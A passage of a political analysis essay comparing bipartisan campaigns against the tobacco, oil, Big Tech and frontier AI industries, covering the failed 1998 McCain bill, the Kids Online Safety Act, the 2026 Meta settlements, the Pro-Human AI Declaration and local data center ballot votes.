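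That summer, the Republican leaders of Congress added a tax credit to a larger bill. The credit would have offset much of the industry's cost. Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, drew attention to it, and no senator would defend it publicly. The Senate removed it by 95 votes to 3, and Time remarked that Congress normally reached such consensus only on ceremonial measures.

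John McCain, an Arizona Republican, then wrote a bill to turn the agreement into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by 19 votes to 1 in April 1998. By then the companies' payments had risen to about $516 billion over 25 years, cigarettes would cost $1.10 more a pack, and the legal protection was much weaker. The companies withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertising against the bill. The advertisements were mostly about taxes and big government, with little about smoking.

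The Cook Political Report observed that the public hated tobacco companies, and that any candidate who seemed to be working for them would struggle in a close race. But polls also showed that, even before most of the advertising, people suspected that Democrats really wanted more tax money. The companies used this suspicion, so a Republican senator could vote against the bill and say he was defending the smokers who would have to pay.

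On June 17, 57 senators voted to end debate on McCain's bill, three short of the 60 needed, and the bill failed. Fourteen Republicans joined 43 Democrats in support, but nearly all the rest of McCain's party voted no. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Industry Contributed $32 Million Since 1995 to Thwart Public Health Policy* (2001) calculates that the 42 opponents had received an average of $17,902 each from the industry, and the supporters $4,810. Wright's findings are a reason not to conclude from these averages that the contributions bought votes.

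Five months later, the attorneys general of 46 states, both Republicans and Democrats, settled with the four largest manufacturers. The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, which *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes as the largest payment any industry had ever made to the public. The other four states had already settled separately.

Attorneys general could agree when senators could not, partly because no politician had to vote for a tax. Smokers paid anyway, because the companies raised their prices to cover the payments. Every state also got money, including those whose officials had been slow to sue. And the tobacco companies could make a more credible promise to pay than the Sacklers did in 2019, because they were going to keep selling cigarettes. That also gave the states an interest in the industry's survival.

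### Philip Morris breaks ranks

The settlement gave the FDA no authority over cigarettes. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that existing law did not allow Clinton's regulations, so the question went back to Congress.

Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, began to change its tactics in the late 1990s, after unprecedented losses in court and a collapse in its public standing. A 1999 internal presentation suggested that it would be "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. The company soon publicly supported FDA regulation on terms it could accept.

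Philip Morris first sought those terms from its Republican friends. Tom Davis of Virginia and Bill Frist of Tennessee, who had both run their party's congressional campaign committees, introduced bills the company favoured. Public health groups considered these bills far too weak and supported stronger ones. Although the tobacco industry was aligned with the Republican leadership, the stronger bills also had Republican sponsors: Greg Ganske of Iowa in the House, alongside Waxman and John Dingell, and Mike DeWine of Ohio in the Senate, alongside Kennedy. By the end of 2002, Davis had found 17 House sponsors, who had received an average of $12,707 from the industry over four years. The stronger House bill had 127, who had received an average of $613.

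In 2004 Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids agreed on a legislative proposal. Philip Morris sold about half the country's cigarettes, and limits on advertising make it hard for smaller brands to catch up with a market leader. For this reason, its rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard called the proposal the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The Senate approved it by 78 votes to 15 that July as part of another bill, but House negotiators dropped it. In 2008 the House passed a new version, and President George W. Bush threatened a veto.

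The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act finally became law in June 2009, under President Obama. About 70 Republicans voted for it in the House, which passed it by 298 votes to 112, and 23 did so in the Senate, which passed it by 79 to 17. Two Democratic senators were too ill to attend, and the party needed Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate. The only Democratic senator to vote against the bill was Kay Hagan of North Carolina, where Reynolds and Lorillard had their headquarters. Her vote suggests that, on this bill at least, a company in a senator's state could still matter more than party.

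The FDA gained power over ingredients, labels and marketing, but the law forbids it to ban cigarettes outright or cut their nicotine to zero. *Compromise or Capitulation?* presents the law as a poor bargain. It points out that the agency must consider whether a new standard is technically achievable and whether it might create demand for contraband, and predicts years of lawsuits over both. The law also stops states from setting their own product standards, a form of preemption the industry had long wanted.

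An industry aligned with one party can therefore lose, but tobacco lost under unusual conditions. The party that had protected it was out of power, and its largest company, Philip Morris, had changed sides. Both happened before the final vote, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The Senate's 78 votes in 2004, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses, suggest that Philip Morris's change of position mattered a great deal, and that the Democratic victories were needed mainly to get past the House leadership and the White House.

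Voters probably helped too, because Republican leaders had never asked them to like tobacco companies. In a February 2001 poll for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, three in four voters supported FDA authority over tobacco. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, but support that wide cannot have come from Democrats alone. The industry's donations had shifted steeply toward Republicans over the previous decade, but the public does not appear to have divided by party in the same way.

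### What Exxon knew

In autumn 2015, journalists at InsideClimate News and the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Exxon's scientists had studied global warming since the late 1970s, and that the company had later helped to spread doubt about it. Campaigners adopted the slogan "Exxon Knew" and modelled their accusation on the one against tobacco companies. They said Exxon had understood the harm, hidden it and profited.

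This time the attorneys general divided by party from the start. New York's Eric Schneiderman, a Democrat, demanded documents from Exxon in November 2015. The following March he appeared with Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, to announce a coalition of 17 attorneys general that would act on climate change. Sixteen were Democrats, and the other, Claude Walker of the US Virgin Islands, was an independent. If Merkley and Stecula are right that Republicans react against Democratic cues on climate, Gore was a very poor choice of spokesman.

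When Walker demanded documents too, Republican attorneys general Ken Paxton of Texas and Luther Strange of Alabama went to court to support Exxon. The company had its headquarters in Texas, and Strange would later promote the Sacklers' settlement offer. In June 2016, 13 Republican attorneys general warned their colleagues that if playing down climate change was fraud, exaggerating it could be too. Unlike the Republicans who wanted to settle with Purdue, these attorneys general defended what Exxon had said, or at least its right to say it.

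New York took Exxon to trial on the narrower charge that it had misled investors about how it accounted for future climate rules, and lost in December 2019. Massachusetts, Minnesota, California and several other states brought broader cases about deceiving the public. All their attorneys general were Democrats. Nineteen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court in 2024 to block five such lawsuits, and the court declined in 2025.

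The oil industry favored Republicans long before the Exxon campaign, so the campaign cannot have created this alignment, though it may have strengthened it. Republicans received about 66% of fossil fuel companies' election money in 1992, according to Skeptical Science's *The fossil fuel industry spent $219 million to elect the new U.S*. By the 2020 election, the figure for oil and gas was more than 80%, according to Inside Climate News' *The Oil Market May Have Tanked, but Companies Are Still Giving Plenty* (2020). The Texas Tribune (2024) found an even wider split in the next presidential cycle, with more than $25 million going to Republicans and conservative groups and $3.6 million to the other side.

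Voters had also divided before the campaign. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country. A decade earlier, 58% of Democrats had said so, and the Republican share was almost the same as in 2022. The question was about the climate, not Exxon, but someone who doubts that warming is a serious threat has little reason to be angry at a company for hiding it. The parties never disagreed about smokers' lung cancer in the same way.

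Karol found that energy and mining jobs had shifted toward Republican constituencies, which made the division harder to overcome. By contrast, Democrats in Congress had once defended tobacco growers, which gave reformers opponents in both parties but also kept tobacco from becoming a partisan issue.

The remedies also differed in how many people would pay for them. Purdue's settlement cost the public almost nothing, and a cigarette tax fell on the roughly one quarter of adults who smoked in the late 1990s, but nearly every household buys fuel. The lawsuits ask oil companies for damages, but most of the people behind them also want the country to burn much less oil, and opponents could easily say that this would make driving more expensive. If $1.10 on a pack of cigarettes was enough to defeat McCain's bill, a charge on petrol was never going to be easier to pass.

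Oil companies can still become villains to both parties when the complaint is high fuel prices. In April 2006, with petrol close to $3 a gallon, the Republican leaders of both houses, Bill Frist and Dennis Hastert, asked President Bush to have the industry investigated for price gouging. Democrats had been demanding the same for months.

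## Big Tech platforms

The largest internet companies have angered both parties for years over many issues at once, whereas oil companies do so mainly when petrol is expensive. "Big Tech" usually means Google (which owns YouTube), Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Amazon and Apple. Critics often add Microsoft, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter). By 2021 Republicans and Democrats were both threatening these companies with new laws, though some of their complaints were nearly opposite.

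### Too much moderation, or too little

Conservatives mainly accused the platforms of censoring them. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Joe Biden's son Hunter, and Facebook limited how far it spread. After the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended Donald Trump. Progressives accused the companies of crushing competitors, tracking users to sell advertising, and profiting from falsehoods about elections and vaccines.

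On speech, each side's remedy would have made the other side's complaint worse. A 2021 Texas law barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. That year Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a Senate bill to remove legal protection from platforms whose algorithms promoted health misinformation during a public emergency. A company might have faced a lawsuit in Texas for demoting a post against vaccines, or under Klobuchar's bill for promoting it.

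Trump and Biden agreed in 2020 that Congress should repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Trump wanted to punish platforms for taking posts down, while Biden wanted to punish them for leaving posts up. Congress did not repeal it. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent the Texas law and a similar one from Florida back to lower courts, but the majority indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to display. That reasoning also makes it hard for Democrats to require more moderation.

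The complaint about surveillance ran into a different problem, a disagreement over whether federal law should preempt state law. There was little disagreement about whether the companies deserved regulation, and in July 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. Speaker Nancy Pelosi would not back it because it would have overridden stronger protections in California, her home state, and it never reached the floor.

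### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

Conservatives found monopoly the easiest of the left's complaints to share. In 2019 Elizabeth Warren proposed breaking up the largest companies. Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, also came to see their market power as dangerous, partly because someone banned by a dominant platform has few other places to speak. In October 2021 Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have barred the biggest platforms from unfairly favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. For instance, Amazon could not have pushed a rival's batteries down its search results just to sell its own.

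The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022. All 11 Democrats voted for it, as did five Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz of Texas. Cruz hoped it would protect businesses that platforms mistreated because of their opinions.

Some Democrats worried that he might be right, because one clause would have stopped platforms from applying their terms of service unequally to similar businesses. In June 2022 four Democratic senators, including Ron Wyden of Oregon and Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin, asked Klobuchar to make clear that companies could still remove hate speech and falsehoods. The bill's supporters thought it already allowed this, and an explicit exemption might have driven away Republicans who hoped the bill would prevent such removals. The coalition depended on leaving the point vague, much as the drys had depended on the vagueness of the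 word "intoxicating".

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, never scheduled a vote. He said the bill lacked the 60 votes it needed, though its sponsors thought it had them. The companies and their trade groups spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising against it. House Republican leaders preferred to attack the platforms over censorship, and after winning the House that November they passed over Buck for chair of the antitrust subcommittee. Klobuchar and Grassley reintroduced the bill in 2023, but neither chamber has voted on it. At this point the platforms, like the distillers, had allies in both parties, so the rival mechanism cannot explain the defeat.

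### The Kids Online Safety Act

The charge that the platforms harmed children had the widest support. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and Congress internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, responded with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Although Blackburn was hostile to the companies, she had voted against Klobuchar's bill in committee.

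KOSA's central provision is a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression and compulsive use. The argument over moderation returned because someone has to decide which features cause such harms. In 2023 Blackburn spoke of protecting children "from the transgender in this culture" shortly before promoting the bill. Her staff denied any connection, but gay and transgender groups feared that Republican attorneys general would use the law against material about gay and transgender people. In February 2024 the sponsors moved enforcement of the duty of care from the states to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alone, and several of those groups then dropped their opposition.

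The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) on July 30, 2024, by 91 votes to 3. Democrat Ron Wyden and Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee voted no. The vote is better evidence for the claim about shared villains than anything Congress did about Purdue, because the bill set rules that the accused companies would have to follow.

House Republican leaders, including Speaker Mike Johnson, stopped the bill because they feared that regulators would use the duty of care to suppress conservative speech. Elon Musk, who owned X, and Donald Trump Jr. endorsed a revised version in December 2024, but Johnson still did not hold a vote. The left and the right therefore shared a fear that the other party's officials would define harm.

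The House produced its own package, the KIDS Act, which contained a version of KOSA without the duty of care. A House committee approved it along party lines on March 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, then negotiated a compromise. House leaders changed or removed the most polarizing parts, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House passed the package on June 29 by 267 votes to 117, above the two-thirds that its fast-track procedure required. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, supported it but said, "It's not how I would write the bill. But we're not in the majority," according to an article on his office's website.

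Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) called the KIDS Act "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*. Their own bill had 75 cosponsors by then. Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had promised a vote on the senators' bill at a rally in May. Mothers who blamed social media for their children's deaths joined a chant of "Mark it up" at the rally. The committee approved the bill in August by a unanimous voice vote (CT Mirror, 2026).

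Senators from both parties were defending one bill against a House compromise that also had bipartisan support. Disagreement about the remedy was the obstacle, and it no longer followed party lines very closely. Civil libertarians opposed both versions. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* that the House package would push services to verify the age of every user, including adults.

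The White House complicated matters further by offering to support KOSA in exchange for preemption of state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that in mid-November senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill. More than two years after the 91–3 vote, KOSA had still not become law.

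### Meta in court

In October 2023 a bipartisan coalition of 33 attorneys general sued Meta in federal court, and others sued in their own states. They accused the company of designing Instagram and Facebook to keep children hooked and misleading the public about the risks. Dave Yost of Ohio, one of the Republicans who had wanted to accept Purdue's offer in 2019, said that children on the platforms were vulnerable to bullies and predators. Michelle Henry, a Pennsylvania Democrat, emphasised companies' profits from children's mental health. Newsio quotes both and notes that Democrats stayed silent about Republicans' separate claims of censorship.

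The first verdicts came on consecutive days in March 2026. In New Mexico, Attorney General Raúl Torrez, a Democrat, had accused Meta of exposing children to sexual exploitation. On March 24 a Santa Fe jury found that the company had wilfully broken the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The award was below the roughly $2.1 billion the state had asked for, although the jury imposed the legal maximum of $5,000 for each violation it counted, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026). At that rate, the award covers 75,000 violations.

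The next day a Los Angeles jury found Google and Meta negligent and blamed them for the depression and anxiety of a young woman, known as Kaley, who had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively since she was a small child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. The sum was tiny for such companies, but thousands of people had brought similar claims.

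On June 9 Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial in the Los Angeles case and rejected their argument that Section 230 protected them, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance in New Mexico, the legal category for harms such as pollution that affect a whole community. He ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for mental health screening, treatment and education over five years. An IAPP analysis compares this payment to the cost of an environmental cleanup, whereas the jury's earlier award penalized past conduct. Together, the two New Mexico awards total $942 million. Meta and Google appealed in the Los Angeles case, and Meta said it would also appeal in New Mexico.

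The states' federal trial against Meta opened in Oakland on August 18. Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that no prospective juror would say during jury selection that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children. Eight days after the trial opened, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It admitted no wrongdoing, and a federal judge approved the deal the same day.

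Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its rivals cooperate. Reports of a total near $18 billion include a separate agreement with Texas. Even if Meta pays the full $17.1 billion, the average annual payment will be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. The changes to the product may matter more. According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts from these users, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and pay for an independent auditor.

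The extra $5 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar rules and paying the same amount between them. Meta, like Philip Morris in 2004, was trying to make sure its competitors would face the same restrictions, and this condition also gave nearly every state a financial reason to pursue them.

Attorneys general had split almost entirely along party lines over Purdue's first offer, but only Florida rejected Meta's terms outright. Its Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payouts "peanuts". New Mexico stayed out because it had already won its own case. Meta could guarantee its payments, which the Sacklers had refused to do, so the result supports Josh Stein's view that the earlier split was more about risk than party.

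### Why the courts went further than Congress

A bill must pass a committee and both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and any of several leaders can block it by not acting. An attorney general can sue without a legislative leader's approval, and Torrez needed only one judge and one jury. After juries ruled against Meta, every remaining case put pressure on it to settle, including suits by about 1,200 school districts. In May, Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled with the school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, whose case was the first of these to approach trial (Fortune, 2026).

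The lawsuits also avoided the argument over moderation, because lawyers for the states and for Kaley did not have to say which posts a platform should remove. They attacked the products' design, including features that encourage compulsive use, and the companies' statements about safety. A conservative who objected to predators and a progressive who objected to manipulation for profit could therefore support the same case. KOSA's sponsors also wrote about design, but they were asking for a new rule without knowing who would enforce it in the future, while the courts were applying old laws on negligence, deception and nuisance to past conduct.

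A settlement can also contain terms that Congress might not be able to impose. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Jackson (2026) reports that some observers argued Meta's concessions would have failed constitutional scrutiny if a law or court order had required them. Because Meta agreed to the terms, the constitutional question became less urgent.

But the courts' reach is limited. Appeals could still overturn the two verdicts. Biedscheid concluded that federal children's privacy law barred him from ordering age checks for children under 13, and KANW (2026) reported Torrez's complaint that decades-old laws still limited what he could do. The states' deal does not cover TikTok or YouTube. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at Oakland, objected that the deal lets Meta define harm, and compared the daily limit to letting a child have two hours of cigarettes.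 In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026), Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said that only Congress could make the protections permanent and apply them to every platform.

Meta settled again in October 2026, during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

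### The executives turn to Trump

Before 2024, the platforms' corporate PACs divided donations fairly evenly between the parties, while their employees strongly favoured Democrats. *Wired* calculated in October 2020 that workers at six large technology companies had given nearly 20 times as much to Biden as to Trump. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave about $400 million to support election offices that year. The money was officially nonpartisan, but many Republicans believed it had helped Biden. In a book published shortly before the 2024 election, Trump threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison if he did anything illegal to influence it.

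Several executives were already moving toward Trump. Musk endorsed him in July 2024 and spent more than $250 million on the election. In August Zuckerberg wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, that the Biden administration had been wrong to press Meta to remove posts about COVID-19. Meta, Amazon and Google each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, personally gave the same amount. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States two weeks before the ceremony. Zuckerberg, Musk, Cook, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google had prominent seats at the inauguration. During 2025 Meta, X and YouTube together paid about $60 million to settle Trump's lawsuits over his suspended accounts.

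Companies that nobody had accused of censorship also gave to Trump's 2025 inauguration, which raised a record of about $239 million. As with tobacco after 1994, part of the shift was simply toward whoever had won. But the platforms had a particular reason to move quickly, because Trump had threatened them. Their case differs somewhat from the rival mechanism, since they turned for protection to one of their loudest accusers.

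In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations hurt American technology companies, but his administration did not drop the big antitrust cases at home. The FTC had sued Facebook in December 2020, during Trump's first term, and it took Meta to trial in April 2025 despite Zuckerberg's lobbying. Meta won that November, and the FTC appealed. The Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but the judge refused in September 2025. At a White House dinner two days later, Trump congratulated Pichai and blamed the prosecution on Biden, although Trump's own Justice Department had filed the case in October 2020.

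That remark was an unusually clear elite cue, since it recast a Republican lawsuit as a Democratic one. Other Republicans did not follow it consistently. Hawley held a hearing in April 2025 at which a former Facebook executive accused the company of cooperating with China, and in August he began investigating Meta's chatbots over sexualised conversations with children. Steve Bannon kept attacking the technology executives around Trump, and Republican attorneys general continued to sue Meta.

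The complaint about censorship faded. Meta could easily satisfy it by moderating less, but it could not satisfy parents that way. On March 26, 2026, the day after the Los Angeles verdict, Zuckerberg visited the office of John Thune, the Republican who decides which bills reach the Senate floor. A photograph of the visit accompanies Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), but it does not show what the two men discussed.

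### Whether Republican voters followed

The best long-running evidence comes from the Pew Research Center. It asked American adults whether social media companies have too much power in politics, and separately asked users of Twitter (later X) whether the site is mostly good for American democracy.

| Answer | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media companies have too much political power | 2020 | 82% | 63% |
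| | 2024 | 84% | 74% |
| Twitter/X is mostly good for democracy (users only) | 2021 | 17% | 47% |
| | 2024 | 53% | 26% |

On the general question, the gap between the parties fell from 19 points to 10 because Democrats became more critical while Republicans' views hardly changed. Opinion about the industry became slightly less polarized, but the parties agreed only that there was a problem. Republicans may have been thinking of suspended accounts and Democrats of foreign propaganda.

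Opinion of X changed completely after Musk bought it in 2022, loosened moderation and restored many banned accounts, including Trump's. Republican users came to view it more favorably, and Democratic users less favorably. Pew surveyed only users, so some of the change may come from people joining or leaving the site. The survey came before Musk endorsed Trump, so Republicans were probably responding more to how he ran the site and to his increasingly open quarrels with the left than to his political spending.

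Zuckerberg got much less for his efforts. In a Pew survey taken shortly after the inauguration, about 60% of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats viewed him unfavourably, whereas most Republicans liked Musk. Attending the ceremony evidently did not undo years of accusation within weeks. The poll doesn't measure later Republican opinion, but nothing elected Republicans did in 2026 suggests that their voters wanted them to defend Meta.

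### The four questions

Conservatives and progressives accused the platforms of different offences, and their accusations about speech conflicted. Meta took advantage of this conflict when it cut back moderation to please Republicans. The two sides' accusations about harm to children were similar enough that each could quote the other's witnesses.

Republicans and Democrats agreed on remedies only in general terms. Both wanted less monopoly and safer products, but they disagreed when they had to decide whether a competition law would protect hate speech or what counted as harm. Lawsuits let them postpone those decisions, and the settlement left some of them to Meta.

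Senate votes stayed bipartisan, and by June 2026 House votes were too. Republicans and Democrats also still held similar opinions of the industry in general, although they split sharply over X. None of this is evidence that they came to dislike each other less.

Big Tech's money and executives moved toward the Republican president after 2024, long after the accusations against the companies began. He gave the companies more protection abroad than at home, and much of his party kept attacking them over harm to children. The platforms were better connected in Washington in 2026 than Purdue ever was, but Meta still agreed to pay the states more than the Sacklers did.

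## The left-right coalition against AI companies

States did more than Congress to force Meta to change its products. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, could expect similar pressure. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to spare them by stopping states from regulating AI. Opposition to that attempt brought together many of the people who have since campaigned against these companies.

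### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Few people had noticed the provision, so opponents organised only after the vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill, then said she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted no if she had. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Greene ended up on the same side as Bernie Sanders, the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey, union leaders, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon.

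The ban's opponents had different reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that it would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors defended states' powers in a letter that also praised Trump's vision of "American AI dominance". Bannon was angrier at the companies, and said that "tech bros" could not be left unregulated for a decade.

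Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, negotiated a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn that would have lasted five years and exempted some state laws. The deal fell apart after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, then proposed removing the provision altogether, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

Senators agreed less than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was bound to fail. The outcome depended on a few Republicans, including Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, because their party could have passed the budget without any Democratic votes. The Senate had been almost as united against the tobacco tax credit in 1997, a year before John McCain's bill failed there.

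The opponents also did not have to agree on how to regulate AI. Paxton wanted a "light touch" and senators on the left wanted much stricter rules, but leaving the decision to the states suited them all. In 2025 they only had to disrupt a policy, and Hurlburt and Polimedio found that transpartisan coalitions were better at disrupting policies than at constructing them.

The plan was back by November, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found Republicans openly split over it. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, blamed Trump's technology adviser, David Sacks, calling him a representative of Big Tech. Chris Murphy of Connecticut said that the AI industry "controls this White House". Their accusations are nearly the same, but Toscano wanted Trump to listen to his own voters, while Murphy,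 as a Democrat, had reason to want Trump to lose them.

### A declaration from New Orleans

The opponents of the ban had no common programme until the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, helped them write one. From January 26 to 28, 2026, the institute hosted a meeting in New Orleans of church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had once urged Sanders to run for president, and commentators from Trump's movement. According to the institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, members of the coalition had drafted the programme at several workshops and went to New Orleans to ratify it.

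The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on March 4. Its supporters on the left included the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America, Ralph Nader and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the country's largest union federation. Bannon signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Toscano's institute and Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. So did Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers.

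The preamble casts AI companies as villains without naming any. It says they are running a "race to replace" people as creators, counsellors and companions, and then in most jobs, which concentrates power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, was blunter in the announcement, accusing AI companies of harming children and ruining lives and warning that power would end up with "a handful of billionaires". Toscano accused Silicon Valley and the federal government, which his own side controlled, of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person.

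Some of the 33 principles are specific. The signatories want criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children. They want companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and they reject legal personhood for AI. They would prohibit superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it.

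Other principles leave the difficult choices open. A union could read the principle that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly" as a call for higher taxes on the companies, and a conservative could read it as a call for more competition. The Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for a more open internet, signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration. None of the principles deals with China or data centers, or settles whether federal or state law should come first, even though many of the signatories had come together over the states' powers.

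Signing required little of the people whom the announcement singled out, because none of them held elected office and so none would have to vote on a bill. The list of supporters is also open to almost anyone and has grown to include a Norwegian secondary school, so its length is not significant. The willingness of Bannon and the president of a teachers' union to appear on it together is more significant, because their followers might object.

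The coalition against AI companies has a visible organiser, which planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising in five states. Prison reformers on the right, by contrast, had avoided coordinating closely with the left. The organiser belongs to neither populist camp. It has long worried that people could lose control of advanced AI, and it needs allies because populists on both sides have far more supporters than AI safety groups do.

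### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute held an all-day "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on September 15, 2026, to persuade Congress to act faster. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie". Bannon spoke next and said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore".

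Robert Reich, President Clinton's labour secretary, took this as a sign that anger at the rich was replacing anger at other targets. In The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026), he noted that both men had attacked the corporate oligarchs behind AI. He argued that Republicans had long directed populist anger at immigrants and other scapegoats, and that most Democrats had directed theirs at Trump. In the experiment by Gennaioli and colleagues, thinking about an economic enemy instead of a cultural one slightly narrowed the gap between cultural camps, which suggests that Reich could be partly right.

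But party politics still came up in the speeches. Sanders said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and he called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing". A Republican who came to hear Bannon would also have heard Sanders attack the president.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed most clearly about China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to first "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party, denying it chips and access to American technology, and then turn to regulation at home. A government could in principle do both, but each plan makes the other harder, because Sanders needs China's cooperation and Bannon would start by cutting China off.

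The companies had also become harder to portray as opposed to all restraint. According to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026), AI chief executives were calling for a slowdown by the time of the conference, while Trump wanted to go faster.

### Data centers on the ballot

AI models run in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. Some data centers need as much electricity as a city. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and went against the industry in 40. The most detailed count is in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centers and defeated 13 that favoured them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters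 rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centers.

Other published totals differ mainly in what they count. *Voters Reject Data Centers At The Ballot Box* (Scott, 2026) reports 46 of 47 for all of 2026, which includes six earlier votes. The industry lost all 21 measures in Ohio, but *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (Van Wert Independent, 2026) also gives a count of 18 Ohio communities, because the city of Wilmington voted separately on four pieces of land. Counting communities instead of measures also explains how *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) could arrive at slightly fewer than 40. Three more measures were due for a vote in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

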